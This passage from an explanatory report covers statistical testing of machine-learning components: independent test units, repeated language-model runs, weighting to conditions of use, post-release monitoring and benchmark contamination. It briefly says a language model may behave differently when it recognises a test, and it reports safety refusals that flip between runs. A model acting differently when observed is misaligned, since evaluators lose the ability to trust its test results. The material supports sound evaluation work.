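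Each transfer has a 95% confidence interval for the average share of wrong boxes in the new condition. The target was met if the whole interval lay at or below the limit, and not met if the whole interval lay above it. If the interval contained the limit, the result was inconclusive. Showing that the target is met at a limit of 0.01 takes at least 299 independent units to select a threshold and another 368 to test it, all from the new condition. The test needs more units because its interval is two-sided. Both numbers rise if any unit has an accepted wrong box.

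The 240 outcomes covered different transfers, indicators, limits and random divisions of the data. Of these, 168 were conclusive when each frame counted as one independent test, but only 5 were when each recorded sequence did. All five were on nuScenes, at a limit of 0.1 that Patel and Jung had included for exploration, and all five met the target.

Neither nuScenes nor KITTI had enough recordings to show that any of the target limits (0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001) was met. After some scenes were set aside to define the candidate thresholds, nuScenes had 68 for selection and 67 for testing, with only 9 to 12 rain scenes in each part. KITTI had 20 to 22 drives for selection, but even a limit of 0.1 requires 29. For limits of 0.001 and below, there were too few units even when every frame counted as one unit.

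Dividing the data randomly by frame had also put frames from the same recording into both the selection and the test parts. To check whether this explained the frame-level findings, Patel and Jung kept each recording in one part but still counted frames. Every transfer that had clearly exceeded its limit before did so again. The exceeded limits are therefore worth investigating, although their stated error probabilities no longer hold.

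Some of these failures would not have shown up in AUROC, a common quality measure. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong box has a higher uncertainty value than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One indicator's AUROC rose slightly, from 0.844 in clear weather to 0.856 in rain. But with a threshold selected for a limit of 0.1, the average share of wrong boxes rose from 0.09 to 0.17, because the detector made more errors in rain and they were distributed differently across frames. The rain scenes also differed in place and traffic, so rain itself may not be the cause.

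AUROC rose from 0.749 on nuScenes to 0.905 on KITTI, although about 25% of the wrong boxes passed the same threshold on KITTI, compared with 8% on nuScenes. The uncertainty values were lower overall on KITTI, and AUROC does not reflect such a shift because it depends only on the order of the values. It fell only with distance, for example from 0.915 to 0.845 on KITTI, as the indicator became worse at separating correct boxes from wrong ones.

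A threshold can meet its limit and still be useless. At a limit of 0.01, meaning that at most 1% of frames may contain a wrong accepted box, the transferred thresholds that passed kept at most 29% of the correct boxes. Every correct box they rejected was a car that the planning software never received. A frame with no accepted boxes counts as having no wrong ones, so a threshold that leaves boxes in fewer than 1% of frames meets the limit even if all those boxes are wrong. Patel and Jung want every pass reported with the share of correct boxes kept, and they call for a second target on missed objects.

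### Prompts and repeated runs

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a harmful request once and comply the next time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Test results then vary for two reasons: some prompts are harder than others, and the same prompt gets different answers. For n independent prompts with K runs each, Miller gives

variance of the score = (variance between prompts + variance between runs ÷ K) ÷ n

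Running each prompt more times reduces only the variance between runs of the same prompt. Adding prompts reduces that variance and the variance between prompts. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. Compared with one run per prompt, two runs lower the total variance by a third and four lower it by half, but no number of runs can lower it by more than two thirds.

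Real models can gain even less from repeated runs. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 99 programming problems to 16 models, with five runs per problem under each of two instructions. On average, a model's five runs on a problem all succeeded or all failed about 80% of the time. The median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.74, so 495 runs gave about as much information as 125 independent ones. Unlimited runs of the same problems would have raised that only to 133. Compared with one run per problem, they would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the model whose results varied most between runs. The temperature was 0.3, and repetition would probably help more at a higher one.

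Agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps with tools, are often less consistent. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of such tasks. The paper still recommends spreading a fixed number of runs over as many tasks as possible. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. Yet the paper also gives a formula for the standard error that divides by the total number of runs, as if all were independent, which Miller warns against.

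Zhou and colleagues found that pooled intervals were about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems. They were twice as wide as necessary for a claim about the same 99 problems, because the difficulty of a fixed set does not vary by chance. Safety claims are usually about new inputs, because the failure rate refers to demands drawn from the conditions of use. Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts, where differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that most of the remaining noise usually comes from variation between runs. On 164 programming problems, comparing answers problem by problem and averaging several runs reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

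Testers sometimes set the temperature to zero to remove the variation between runs. If the product runs at a higher temperature, they are then testing a different configuration from the product's. Miller adds that this can make the score less precise, because the differences between questions grow. At the normal temperature, a model might answer one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At zero, it may always get the first right and the second wrong.

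*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) examines how unreliable one run per prompt can be. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A scoring model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The label changed at least once for 18–28% of the prompts, depending on the model, although some of these changes came from the scoring model. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label of all 20 answers in 92.5% of cases, three answers did in 95.1% and ten did in 97.8%. Among the five answers at the same temperature, one answer matched the majority 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.

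These percentages measure how well a few runs determine a prompt's majority label, but that label is a poor measure of safety. One request for harmful instructions led to 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones, so its label was "partial" even though the model fully complied 40% of the time. Testers can estimate a failure rate without these labels by drawing prompts independently from the conditions of use and running each once, at the product's own temperature. Every run is then an independent test, and the estimate already accounts for the randomness of the answers.

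What counts as one test changes if users can retry. A prompt that produces a harmful answer one time in ten has a 65% chance of producing at least one in ten attempts. In Larsen's data, for prompts that a model had complied with at least once, the median expected number of attempts before it complied was two. If the safety claim concerns an attacker who may try ten times, one test is an attack of up to ten attempts, and the test fails if any attempt succeeds.

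Thousands of runs can amount to very few independent tests if they repeat the same tasks. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) studied whether models write more secure code when they see security tests first. They collected 2,705 complete attempts at 31 tasks, but used the tasks as the units of analysis. Showing the tests raised the average rate of correct and secure code by 19.3 percentage points, but none of their comparisons between methods was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Suppose a single model had made 2,705 attempts at those tasks without a security fault. The upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.11% if each attempt counted as an independent test, but 9% if each task did.

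Reworded prompts do not count as independent tests either. *Brittlebench* (2026) treats them as nested within the original item because they share its difficulty. Some sources of variation remain no matter how many items, wordings and runs testers average over. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists the choice of model, temperature and scoring method among them, because every result in the test shares the same choice.

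Repeated tests of ordinary software have the same limitation. Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, ran a programming library's tests 10,000 times for each of 23 releases. They found 62 tests that sometimes passed and sometimes failed, and over half of these failed with a probability of one in 1,000 or less. But they point out that repetition cannot reveal causes of failure that their set-up never activated, such as a different test order.

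### Choosing the unit before collecting data

Choosing a unit starts with the safety requirement, which defines one failure. For the stop-sign detector, that is a failed approach, so a unit cannot be smaller than an approach. Testers then have to ask what two approaches could share that would make both fail. Ten approaches on the same wet evening share the weather and any dirt on the lens, so the drive is a safer unit. Ten drives past the same sign share its faded paint or overhanging branch. For a chatbot, the shared element may be a template used to generate 500 prompts, or a document that 20 questions refer to.

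Even a whole recording may be too small to count as one independent test. Patel and Jung note that some nuScenes scenes are cut from the same continuous log and share a vehicle, day and weather, so their 150 scenes may amount to fewer than 150 independent tests.

Fixing the unit in advance lets testers calculate how much to record and removes the temptation to choose whichever unit gives the better result. They need the required number for each condition they want to make a claim about. Patel and Jung fixed their limits and conditions in advance but added the analysis by sequence later. If they had planned for recorded sequences at a limit of 0.01, they would have known they needed 667 separate rain recordings, 299 to select a threshold and 368 to test it.

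Once the unit is fixed, all results from one unit belong in the same part of the data, and each result needs a label that identifies its unit. The budget should go mainly to new units. For language models, Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem to estimate the correlation, then spending the rest on new problems. The best number of runs depends on how expensive a new problem is compared with another run:

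best number of runs = √((variance between runs ÷ variance between problems) × (cost of a problem ÷ cost of a run))

The first ratio was 0.28 in their data, so five runs per problem made sense only if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as a run. A new problem could well cost that much when experts have to write and check it.

### Does the strictest unit waste data?

Counting only recordings treats 40 frames as one. If r is really 0.2, the nuScenes frames are worth 680 independent frames, not 150, and a tester who counts recordings will do over four times as much driving as necessary. Patel and Jung accept that their analysis by sequence discards the variation within sequences.

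The cluster bootstrap uses every frame but accounts for the grouping by resampling whole groups. From 150 scenes, the analyst draws 150 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates the failure rate over all frames in the drawn scenes. The analyst repeats this thousands of times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the rates as the confidence interval. The interval is wider when failures cluster in a few scenes than when they are spread evenly, because the rate varies more between draws. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 such draws, with tasks as the groups.

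Multilevel models also estimate how much the failure rate varies between groups and how much results vary within them. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides a Bayesian version for AI evaluations. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares multilevel models with the cluster bootstrap and methods that ignore groups. Ignoring groups produced biased estimates that could make AI models look different when they were not. The cluster bootstrap avoided this, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On an agent benchmark, the multilevel estimate of how much reasoning helped was four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

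This stability depends on assumptions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards institute NIST, recommends multilevel models for benchmark results. NIST's *New Report* explains that these models often give narrower intervals than simple averages but assume more about the data, and that analysts can check only some of those assumptions.

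Both methods work best when there are enough failures to show how they cluster. Benchmarks often have that many, but tests of a component nearly ready for release seldom do. If no frame contains a failure, every bootstrap draw has a failure rate of zero, and the interval has zero width, just like the ordinary error bar. A multilevel model still gives a bound, but it depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions about variation between scenes. A developer who wants to count 150 failure-free scenes as 680 independent tests therefore needs evidence that r is no higher than 0.2, and that evidence must come from data in which a similar component did fail.

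## Matching the tests to the conditions of use

A bound on the failure rate holds only for the conditions tested. If testers drive 3,000 independent approaches to stop signs, all in dry weather, the result bounds the failure rate in dry weather but not in rain.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a trained network which has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input. The randomness in its failures comes from which inputs it meets. Its failure rate can therefore change from place to place, because the inputs it gets wrong are more common in some places than in others. Pai's example is a camera system that warns pilots of no-entry signs on the ground at an airport. The permitted probability of missing a sign also depends on where the system is used. Pai halves it on the assumption that an aircraft meets two such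 signs per flight, so an airport with more signs would need a stricter limit.

### The operational profile

The operational profile describes how often each kind of input or condition occurs in use. For a chatbot the conditions might be languages or topics, and for a stop-sign detector they might be types of weather. If the conditions do not overlap and together cover all use, then

overall failure rate = sum over all conditions of (share of use × failure rate in that condition)

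Suppose 5% of approaches happen in rain, where the detector misses 2% of signs, and 95% in dry weather, where it misses 0.1%. The overall miss rate is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.195%. A test set that is half rain would give 1.05%, more than five times the true rate, and one with only 1% rain would give 0.12%. Both figures are wrong even though every label and score is correct, and adding tests in the same proportions would make them more precise without correcting them.

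Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives an example in which two testers check the same classifier of cats and dogs, each with 1,000 images. The classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The tester whose images are mostly cats reports an accuracy of 94%, and the one with mostly dogs reports 86%. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%, which both testers could have calculated by weighting their results for each animal by those proportions.

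### Weighting a test set full of hard cases

For tests of safety systems, Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, recommend that the number of tests in each class of demand be proportional to its frequency in use. Verification sets for learned components seldom look like that. They deliberately contain extra hard cases, and the University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* asks for evidence on every defined operating scenario. Such a set gives an estimate of the failure rate in use only once each result has a weight:

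weight = share of the condition in use ÷ share of the condition in the test set

In the test set that is half rain, each rain result has a weight of 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1 and each dry result has a weight of 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9. The weighted failure rate is 0.5 × 0.1 × 2% + 0.5 × 1.9 × 0.1% = 0.195%, which matches the expected failure rate in use.

Weighting also changes how much the tests are worth. A common formula for the effective sample size is

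effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

It assumes that results vary equally in every condition, which is wrong when one condition produces most of the failures. For 10,000 tests of the detector above, the table compares it with the number of representative tests that would give the same precision. The last column gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the overall failure rate if none of the 10,000 tests had failed.

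| Rain in the test set | Raw failure rate | Weights (rain, dry) | Effective size by the formula | Representative tests with the same precision | Bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.05% | 0.1, 1.9 | 5,500 | 10,100 | 0.057% |
| 19% | 0.46% | 0.26, 1.17 | 8,900 | 14,100 | 0.035% |
| 5% | 0.195% | 1, 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.030% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 5, 0.96 | 8,600 | 3,300 | 0.15% |

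Extra hard cases can therefore improve the estimate of the overall rate. With 19% rain, 10,000 tests are as informative as 14,100 representative ones, because more of them cover the conditions where failures occur. The set with too little rain is more dangerous because its estimate depends mostly on 100 rainy approaches with about two failures, each counted five times, even though the formula treats the set as equivalent to 8,600 representative tests.

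If no test fails, the bound is the rule of three, 3/n, multiplied by the largest weight. This allows for the worst case, in which all the failures that the tests could have missed lie in the condition with the fewest tests relative to its share of use. In the last row, 100 rainy approaches without a miss still allow a failure rate of 3% in rain. Rain makes up 5% of use, so the overall bound is 5% of 3%, or 0.15%. If the test set had contained no rain, the detector might fail on every rainy approach, and the bound could not be below 5% however many dry tests it passed.

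Testers can weight existing results if they know the condition of each test. Wiesbrock recommends this for old test sets, since labelling images by weather or lighting is easier than collecting new ones, but warns that the confidence level has to be recalculated. The weights are also accurate only if the profile is. If rain makes up 10% of use instead of the assumed 5%, the true failure rate is 0.29%, and testers could not detect the error from the test results.

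### Splitting the input space into cells

Rain is a coarse condition. A detector may fail in rain mainly on small signs against a bright sky, and if the rainy tests contain too few of those, no weight for rain as a whole will correct it. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, carry the division much further. They demonstrate it on a classifier that sorts points in a square into two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights:

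1. **Divide the inputs into cells.** The closest two points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so they choose cells 0.004 wide and assume that all points in a cell have the same correct label. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. **Estimate each cell's share of use.** They spread every collected data point into a small smooth hill and add up the hills, a technique called kernel density estimation. The height at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, is its share.
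3. **Estimate each cell's failure rate.** They draw random points in the cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong. If the cell contains data points with different labels, they assume that it always fails.
4. **Add up.** They multiply each share by the cell's failure rate, sum the products, and combine the uncertainties of all the estimates into an upper bound.

The unweighted average of the cells' failure rates was 0.30%. Weighting each cell by its share raised the average to 0.49%, because the classifier made most of its mistakes near the border between the classes, where the data were densest. The upper bound at 97.5% confidence was 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%.

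That precision is hard to believe, given that the error rate on ordinary test data was 1.8%, almost four times as high. One possible reason for the gap is that most cells contain no labelled data, and for these the method uses the label that the classifier gives most often. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts it as right throughout. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption where a model fails across whole regions, and suggest paying people to label those regions. The narrow bound also assumes that the errors in all the estimates are independent, which they consider hard to justify.

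Photographs would need far too many cells, so Dong and colleagues train a second network to compress each image to a few numbers (8 for handwritten digits and 16 for small colour photographs) and estimate the shares in that compressed space. They then test a random selection of small neighbourhoods around existing images. Because these tests stay close to images already collected, they can reveal sensitivity to small disturbances but not kinds of scene missing from the data.

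They applied this version to a small wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs, including stop signs. Training on deliberately disturbed images, a standard way to make a network less sensitive to small changes, reduced the robot's score on ordinary test images from 0.98 to about 0.81. The network trained this way would have done better on a test of sensitivity alone, but the assessment suggested that such a large loss could make the robot less reliable overall. The same training had helped in their other experiments.

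The method's most practical idea is to use different data for its two factors. Estimating failure rates requires labelled images, but estimating shares of use requires only recordings, and a manufacturer can collect millions of these from ordinary cars. Training sets often give the wrong shares because they are deliberately balanced between classes.

### Building a model of the domain

Wiesbrock takes the opposite approach and has people write down the profile. For a system that detects obstacles in front of a train, engineers first list everything that can occur, such as types of track, signals, crossing cars and weather, and divide each property into a few classes. A combination of classes, such as a sharp curve on a regional line in snow at dusk, is an abstract test case.

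Nobody can look up how often every combination occurs, so the engineers enter only the frequency of each single property, for instance from meteorological tables, and describe how the properties depend on each other. Some dependencies are strict, such as no snow in warm weather, while others are approximate, such as the rise and fall of temperature over the day. An algorithm then looks for probabilities of the combinations that reproduce all the single frequencies and fit the dependencies as closely as possible. Testers draw abstract cases from this model and fill in the details, so that a "fast" car becomes one at 87 km/h. If a simulator then renders the scene, the result also depends on the simulator's realism.

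The number of tests comes from a standard formula for distinguishing a component at the limit from one at half the limit. For a limit of 1%, if the first may pass 5% of the time and the second must pass 90% of the time, the formula gives about 2,580 tests, close to the exact calculation of about 2,550. Users have to be careful with Wiesbrock's term "significance level", which means the chance of rejecting the component at half the limit. If they enter the conventional 5% there and the conventional 20% for the other error, the resulting plan will pass a component at the limit 20% of the time.

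Wiesbrock wants the classes refined until the component has the same failure rate throughout each of them, but concedes that this is hardly possible in practice. A more serious weakness is that the frequencies of combinations are calculated, not observed. The tables may give the right shares for fog and for dawn, while the share for fog at dawn depends on how the engineers described the link between them. If failures concentrate in such combinations, an error in their frequencies directly distorts the estimated overall failure rate. The model's advantage is that its assumptions are written down, so a customer or regulator can dispute them before testing starts. A railway research project has made an exploratory trial of the approach, and Wiesbrock names an in-depth trial on a concrete system as the next step.

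### Estimates for each situation

A third method keeps its estimates up to date with data from the field. In Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, the component can run in "shadow mode", where it processes real inputs but nothing acts on its outputs. The engineers divide the domain into situations, each a combination such as fog and dusk. For every situation they count successes and failures, starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to represent ignorance. The expected success rate is then

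(successes + 1) ÷ (observations + 2)

Often the system cannot identify its situation with certainty. If it assigns rain a probability of 80% and a failure occurs, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry count. To estimate the overall failure rate, the method weights each situation's failure rate by how often that situation occurs, and carries over the uncertainty in both the rates and the frequencies.

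Herd and colleagues tested an object detector on 10,000 images from American roads. It found 16,101 people and missed 8,549, an overall success rate of 65.3%. The rate was 65.0% in clear daytime, 58.1% on rainy nights, and 25% in fog at dawn or dusk, the last based on 5 people found and 17 missed. Separating the situations did not change the overall estimate, but it made their measure of uncertainty 21 times larger.

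They cite the foggy situation as one where performance might be adequate and more tests are needed, but the data suggest it is inadequate. Even with 22 observations, an exact 95% interval for the success rate extends only to 45%, well below the rate in clear weather. The interval assumes that the 22 people are independent tests, which they may not be if several appeared in the same few images. CUBICS makes the same assumption in every situation.

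Dividing the tests into finer situations can also raise the expected failure rate. Suppose a component passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the tests are treated as a single group, the formula gives an expected failure rate of about 0.001%. If they are spread evenly over 100 situations, each situation has 1,000 passes and an expected failure rate of about 0.1%, which is also the overall rate. The hundredfold increase comes entirely from the imaginary failures, because the formula adds one for each situation. Ten properties with three values each would give 59,049 situations, most of them empty. Herd and colleagues recognise this problem and propose models that use results from one situation to estimate failure rates in similar ones, but every such model requires an assumption about which situations are similar.

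### A limit on average or in every condition

The detector's overall failure rate of 0.195% meets a limit of 0.2%, although it misses one sign in 50 in rain, ten times the limit. Wiesbrock shows why this can be unacceptable, using the example of a system that may miss at most one person in 100 million on a railway track. The system misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion but one dark-skinned person in 50 million, a rate 200 times as high. If both groups are equally common, the average is still almost exactly at the limit. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit has to hold for each group, and cites the ban on discrimination in the German constitution.

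A limit on the average failure rate controls the total number of failures, while a limit for every condition protects people in the worst one but requires far more tests. For a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, the average claim requires 299 representative tests without a failure. Ten conditions require 299 each, or 2,990 in total. That is enough if the component has to pass in all ten, because a component that exceeds the limit in any condition has at most a 5% chance of passing there. If the developers may drop the conditions it fails and keep the rest, it could wrongly pass in any of the ten. Keeping the total chance of a wrong pass to 5% then takes 528 tests per condition.

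Testing each condition separately also makes a good component more likely to be rejected. A component with a failure rate of 0.1% in every condition passes the single test 74% of the time, but passes all ten only 5% of the time. If the testers allow up to three failures in 773 tests for each condition, it passes all ten about 92% of the time, but this requires 7,730 tests in total.

Rare conditions require extra work because testers must first find them. If fog makes up 0.1% of use, testers who wait for it need about 299,000 approaches to collect 299 in fog. They will usually do better to seek out fog and weight the results afterwards. They can also set a looser limit on the failure rate in fog. A 5% limit needs only 59 tests, and at that share of use, failures in fog would add at most 0.005 percentage points to the overall rate. But a driver in fog would still face the full 5%, so choosing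 the looser limit is a decision about who may bear the risk, and it belongs in the analysis of the whole vehicle.

### Conditions that nobody listed

All three methods can weight only the conditions they include. Herd and colleagues state that their overall estimate does not account for conditions that nobody has encountered or thought of. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) assigns such gaps to a level of uncertainty at which reliable numbers are no longer possible and people have to use qualitative judgement.

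Testers can still estimate an upper bound on the share of current use that their list leaves out. If they examine 3,000 randomly chosen moments of real use and every one fits the list, the rule of three puts the unlisted share below 0.1%, at 95% confidence. This bound is too weak if the component's failure rate must stay below 0.1%, because the component might fail in all the unlisted cases, leaving no allowance for failures in the listed ones. The examiner can also overlook conditions that the list omits. For example, if the list covers only weather and time of day, the examiner might count a moment as fitting it without noticing a stop sign painted on the back of a van.

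Random samples from real use offer better protection here than constructed tests do. If testers draw their clear-weather approaches at random from recordings, painted vans will appear in the set about as often as they do on the road, even if no one thought of them. A set built from Wiesbrock's model contains only what the engineers put into the model. Neither method helps against people who choose inputs because they cause failures, such as chatbot attackers, since past use is a poor guide to what they will try next. A language model that can distinguish tests from real use may also behave differently during testing, even when the prompts match.

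### Drift and monitoring after release

The conditions of use also change after release, which is called drift. Sometimes only the share of each condition changes, for instance when a manufacturer starts selling in a rainier country. The failure rate within each condition then still holds, so testers can reweight the old results with the new shares without running new tests. Dong and colleagues suggest estimating the shares continuously from incoming data, with a detector for sudden changes. This takes little work because the data needs no labels.

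The failure rate within a condition can also change, for example when a city introduces a new sign design or a camera lens ages. The old results then no longer apply, and only new labelled tests can replace them. The two kinds of change can occur together, as they probably did when Patel and Jung applied thresholds from one collection of recordings to another.

Monitoring can miss a change in the failure rate if it gives old data too much weight. Suppose a component has handled 100,000 demands with 100 failures, and its failure rate then rises from 0.1% to 1%. After another 10,000 demands it has failed 100 more times, but its failure rate over all demands is only 0.18%. CUBICS has this weakness because it counts all past evidence equally. Herd and colleagues plan to give older data less weight, which makes the estimate respond faster but leaves fewer tests to support it. A developer who uses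 only the last month of data needs 2,995 failure-free demands every month to maintain a limit of 0.1% on the failure rate.

Collecting enough examples of a rare condition takes a large fleet. If a car passes 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles and 0.1% of those approaches are in fog, collecting 299 foggy approaches takes about 1.5 million miles of driving. Someone also has to establish the right answer for each approach, because a detector's output doesn't show which signs it missed. Map data or a second sensor can supply many of these answers, though they may fail in the same fog.

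Monitoring can therefore correct the share of each condition of use quickly and the rates of common failures within weeks, but it corrects the rates of rare failures slowly, if at all. The failures it finds in shadow mode are harmless. Those it finds after release have already happened to someone, so developers who rely on monitoring to fill a gap in their tests need another safeguard, such as keeping the car out of fog, until they have enough data.

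## Keeping test data apart from development

Even a test set that matches the conditions of use proves little if the developers have already fitted the component to it. To prevent this, AMLAS withholds the verification data from them, but the separation often breaks down, usually by accident.

### Routes into development

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews of research that used machine learning, from 17 fields. All 22 reported leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers. By May 2024, the survey's online list had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. The reviews are not a representative sample, so these counts do not show what share of research is affected. Kapoor and Narayanan consider their count a lower bound because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. They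 also count unrepresentative test sets as leakage, so not every affected study used test data during development.

One common way test data leak into training is through related samples that look separate. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted gene mutations from images of tissue, with images of the same patients in both the training and the test data. The study made a claim about new patients but tested the model on patients from the training data. Driving data have the same problem when frames from one recording end up in both sets, as happened when Patel and Jung divided data randomly by frame. Keeping all the data from each patient or recording in one set prevents this, provided that someone knows which samples are related.

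Preprocessing can also leak information from the test data into the training data. Before training, analysts often fill in missing values, rescale measurements or select which inputs to use, and the leak occurs if they work these steps out from all the data. The 2022 preprint of Kapoor and Narayanan's survey, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, describes a study of civil wars in which the researchers filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Nobody could have found this error by reading the study's paper. The study's complex models appeared to predict wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method, but were not substantively better once the error was corrected.

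Choosing a threshold is a third way that test data can enter development. Suppose a detector discards any box whose confidence is below 0.80, and on 299 test drives it lets one wrong box through. The testers raise the threshold to 0.83, which removes the wrong box, and report 299 drives without a failure. They could have done this with almost any detector, since a high enough threshold discards every wrong box in the test set, so the clean record is almost no evidence about the next drive.

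Developers can also learn from the failures themselves. In an experiment on secure code by Liang and colleagues, language models acted as the developers. They wrote programs, ran visible tests and could revise each program twice before hidden tests checked the final version. Of 465 programs, 213 passed all the visible tests at the first attempt, and 12 of these (6%) failed a hidden test. Another 147 passed the visible tests only after the models revised them using the error logs, and 37 of those (25%) failed a hidden test. Passing the visible tests was therefore much weaker evidence for the repaired programs than for those that passed at first. The repaired programs probably came from harder tasks, which may explain part of the difference, and the experiment included only 31 tasks.

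### Benchmark questions in training data

Language models learn from text collected across the internet, which includes many public tests and their answers. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects, was a standard measure of coding ability until February 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would no longer report scores on it. OpenAI had used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these required a parameter that the task description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software version that had introduced it.

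OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after finding that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) dates the retraction to July 2026.

Outsiders can seldom search a model's training data, but the developers of Olmo 3 publish theirs. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched it for their paper *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. In the data for one training stage, they found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this error. The researchers also looked for training items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found them for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition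 programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Developers usually filter out test questions by matching strings of text, but no single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the reworded duplicates.

Exposure to test data raises a model's score by an amount that depends on the model and on how much exposure it had. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, wrote 2,048 new four-choice tasks whose answers each depended on a private fact that could not be worked out from the task. Singh trained two copies of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared the two copies' answers to each task. Without the fact, the models were right about 25% of the time, as expected from guessing. Exposure raised this by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained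 small models from scratch on text containing copies of a mathematics test. Ten copies or fewer made little difference to the scores, but with about 100 copies the scores reached the ceiling.

These experiments differ on whether rewording a test removes the effect. The gains vanished completely in Schaeffer and colleagues' models, but gains of 3.2 to 10.3 points remained in Singh's. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained four models on 100 leaked questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen. One likely reason for the difference is that Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model had only 344 million parameters and could barely solve any of the problems without copying a memorised solution. A more capable model can recognise the same problem in new words. For models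 of the size now in use, the other two experiments are probably the better guide.

This weakens a popular check, in which auditors compare a model's score on public questions with its score on reworded ones. In Opoku and Banahene's experiment, this check would have detected only about 6 of the 25 points. They also audited five open models and found no advantage for the public wording, but they stress that this does not show that the models are free of contamination.

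Training on leaked test questions can also raise scores on questions that did not leak. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on duplicates of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, and its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Accuracy on the other half still rose by 10 to 11 points when duplicates were as rare as they estimate them to be in real training data. Scores on related tests mostly did not improve, so the model had become better at this test without becoming much better at reasoning.

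A model that can search the web may find the answers during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined agents that answer medical exam questions by searching the web. For 60 of 100 sampled questions from one exam set, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened a page containing both the question and its answer. The researchers estimate that finding such pages raises scores by up to 4%. The remedy is to block the agent's access to pages that contain the test, although an agent without web access is not quite the product that people use.

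Test prompts that leaked into a model's training data are weaker evidence of safety than their number suggests. Suppose a chatbot gives no harmful answer to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, but half of them were in its training data with refusals attached. At most 260 prompts then test anything new, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to 1.15%. If training on the leaked half also taught the model to recognise the style of the others, fewer than 260 count as new tests. Testers can avoid this problem by writing their own prompts and never publishing them, but this works only until someone sends the prompts to a developer whose systems keep them for training.

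### Ten candidates and one limit

Even without leakage, repeated attempts make it more likely that a component that isn't good enough will pass. Suppose ten candidates each have a failure rate exactly at the limit, and each is tested on its own fresh data at 95% confidence. The chance that all ten fail the test is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes.

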